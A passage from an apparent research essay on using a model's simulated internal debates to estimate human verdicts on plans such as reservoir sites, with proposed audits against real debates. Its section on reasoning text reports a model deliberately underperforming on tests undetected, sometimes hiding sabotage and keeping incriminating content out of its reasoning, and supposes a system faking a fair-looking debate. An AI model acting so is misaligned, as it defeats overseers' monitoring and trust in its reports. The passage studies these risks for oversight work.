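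The results suggest that a critic may be of little help to a judge drawn from the same model. Every debater in the study was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so a model that proposes a reservoir site and then criticises it will probably catch some of its own mistakes. But the critic helped only when it was better than the judge at checking solutions. If the simulated judge has all the model's abilities, the critic has no such advantage, and the simulated debate may give much the same result as asking the model directly whether the site is good.

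The target specifies a different judge, usually a person who knows less about dams than the model does. The model could try to simulate that person's ignorance, which would restore the critic's advantage. The estimate would then depend on how well the model predicted whether this person would check the drilling records or trust whoever sounded more confident. If the model imagined too careful a judge, it would expect every misleading case to fail, and if it imagined too passive a judge, it would expect the judge to ignore sound objections.

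### Predicted answers in place of real ones

In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Jonah Brown-Cohen considers a language model that carries out a whole review of caffeine research by predicting what people would say. He writes that it is unclear why anyone would trust the result without checking every predicted answer, which would take far too much work. In doubly-efficient debate, an opponent can at least check a doubtful prediction by asking real people, but a debate simulated inside a model has no real people to ask.

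Suppose the case for a site depends on 100 predicted answers, each with a 99% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is only 37%. A simulated Bob can challenge a prediction, but the model would settle the challenge by making another prediction, probably with the same error.

For this target, the model needs something like the human simulator from the diamond-in-the-vault example, but it must simulate the person after the debate. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence of how well models can do this. The study compared 23 models with human raters on 631 opening speeches, each rated from 1 to 5 by fifteen people. Some models agreed with individual raters as closely as the raters agreed with one another, and strong models ranked the speeches in roughly the same order as the average human ratings.

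The strong models also gave lower scores than people did. This would not affect a search that only compares plans if every score fell by the same amount, but the gap depended on the source of the speech. Qwen-2.5-72B gave speeches by human experts an average of about 4, as people did, but it gave speeches by GPT-2, an early language model, about 1.5, almost two points below the average people gave them. A predicted judge with this bias could rank plans by the style of their descriptions. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may predict people better. The speeches also presented only one side, so the raters never had to weigh an argument against a reply.

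A predicted judge can also be more accurate than the person it is meant to predict. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) gave AI judges the demographic profiles and beliefs of particular people, and had them judge debates about COVID-19. With debate, the AI judges were right 78.5% of the time and the people 70.1% of the time. If both groups judged the same claims, the AI judges must have mispredicted the people's judgments in at least 8% of cases. The city would benefit from this kind of mistake on factual questions, but not on questions of value.

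Carro and colleagues ran the closest test of whether an artificial judge changes its mind as people do. Their debates concerned scientific and technological developments that few people know about. One was about whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. About half of the judges began with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy didn't help them.

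The researchers then instructed AI judges to hold similar beliefs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 50.3% to 60.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 52.3% to 50.8%. Among the Claude judges, accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for those given a false belief and rose from 91.4% to 93.4% for those given a true one. Debate seems to have made these judges hold more firmly to the beliefs they were given, although the changes are small. An estimate of such a judge's verdict would be close to present approval.

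This evidence has limits. The researchers asked the models to judge while holding a belief, not to predict what a particular person would decide. The human results come from about 100 people in each condition. The large difference between Gemini and Claude suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the model, so a developer would have to test the one they plan to retarget.

Real judges also correct the debaters. If a debater in training predicts that a judge will accept an argument and the judge rejects it, the lost reward makes the debater less likely to use that argument again. A simulated judge can't correct the model this way, because its verdicts come from the model's own predictions. If the model wrongly predicts that the mayor would never object to moving graves, the simulated debates will repeat that error no matter how many are run.

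### What the reasoning text records

If a model simulates a debate in its reasoning text, an inspector can read it. She could look through Bob's objections to a site, for example, and notice that he never mentioned the rock. But the text may not explain the model's estimate. In a real debate, the judge decides from the transcript, so an argument that isn't in it can't have persuaded her. A model could write out a debate and still base its estimate on something else, such as its first impression of the plan.

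Kim and colleagues found that changing one direction in the activations altered both the style of the reasoning and the accuracy of the answers, so the two are connected. But in their statistical analysis, they attributed only about a fifth of the gain in accuracy to forms of reasoning that an AI rater could identify in the text, such as checking a step or setting a subgoal. The rest may have come from features of the text that the rater didn't count, or from computation not shown in the text.

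Elasky and colleagues found a clearer mismatch in debates about mathematics, where models often reached the right final answer through steps that made no sense. To check whether the models had memorised the answers, they collected olympiad problems from the previous few months, and the same thing happened. Refuting a step in such a solution doesn't help a judge tell whether its answer is right. The estimated verdict of a simulated debate could likewise be unaffected by the arguments written above it.

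A model may also be able to keep things out of its reasoning text. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and sometimes hide sabotage. These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and in other tests Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions.

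An inspector of a retargeted system would mostly worry about honest mistakes and omissions, which are easier to find than deliberate concealment. But a system with a reason to favour one site could write a fair-looking debate about it. Inspectors can partly test for this by changing the text. If they delete Bob's strongest objection and let the model continue, the estimate should rise. If it stays the same, the objection probably didn't affect it, unless the model has worked the objection out again. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models other than reading their reasoning.

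### Checking the estimate with real debates

Developers could combine simulated and real debates by letting the model estimate every verdict and holding real debates about a random sample of plans. If 5% of the estimates were badly wrong, a sample of 60 plans would have about a 95% chance of including at least one bad estimate. Developers would need about 3,000 debates to have the same chance of catching an error that affects one plan in 1,000. A random sample can therefore reveal a common fault, such as a tendency to underrate strange-looking plans, but it will usually miss the rare large errors that a search is likely to select. So developers should also hold a real debate about each plan the search chooses, before anyone carries it out.

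When a real verdict differs from the estimate, the cause may be unclear. The model might have misjudged the mayor, or it might have foreseen an objection that the real opponent missed. Developers can separate these possibilities by testing the parts of the simulation individually:

- They can show the simulated debate to real people and ask for a verdict. The arguments are then the same in both cases, so any difference comes from the model's prediction of the judge.
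- They can give the simulated case for a plan to a separate opponent, preferably a different model or an engineer with the drilling records, and reward it for finding errors. A serious new objection shows that the simulated Bob was too weak.
- They can plant flaws in some plans and compare how often the simulated critic and the simulated judge notice them. This adapts the audit that Elasky and colleagues recommend before using debate on a new kind of task. If the critic does no better than a judge who sees only the plan, the simulated debate is adding little.

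Targeted challenges can find problems that random checks miss. Brown-Cohen gives the example of Robert Moses, who never held elected office but drafted laws for New York State in which a few phrases gave him enormous power. The legislators who passed the laws didn't realise this. An opponent as skilled as Moses could have pointed out those phrases, and the legislators would have needed to read only those. Similarly, an outside opponent could read a simulated debate, pick the predicted answer that looks most doubtful, and have real people answer that question.

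The number of people needed depends on how small an error developers want to detect. If the model predicts that 75% of residents would accept a point and the true figure is 60%, asking 100 residents will usually expose the difference. If the true figure is 72%, even 800 residents might not be enough. When the judge is a single person on a past date, such as the mayor as of last January, nobody can ask that judge. Developers could ask the mayor today, but repeated debates might influence her, a problem that simulation avoids. Volunteers with similar views could take her place, but the test would then show only how well the model predicts people like the mayor.

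Developers could also train the model to predict the real verdicts, rewarding it for accuracy and not for winning. This would correct its estimates against outside judgments, which simulation alone can't do. The training would also change the model's parameters, so researchers would have to confirm afterwards that the search still targeted the model's concept of the verdict.

Real debates can't reveal a flaw that both the simulated and the real debaters miss. If neither group knows that the limestone dissolves, the real verdict will match the estimate, and the estimate will pass the check. An opponent with different knowledge reduces this risk, as does evidence that doesn't come from a model, such as drilling records.
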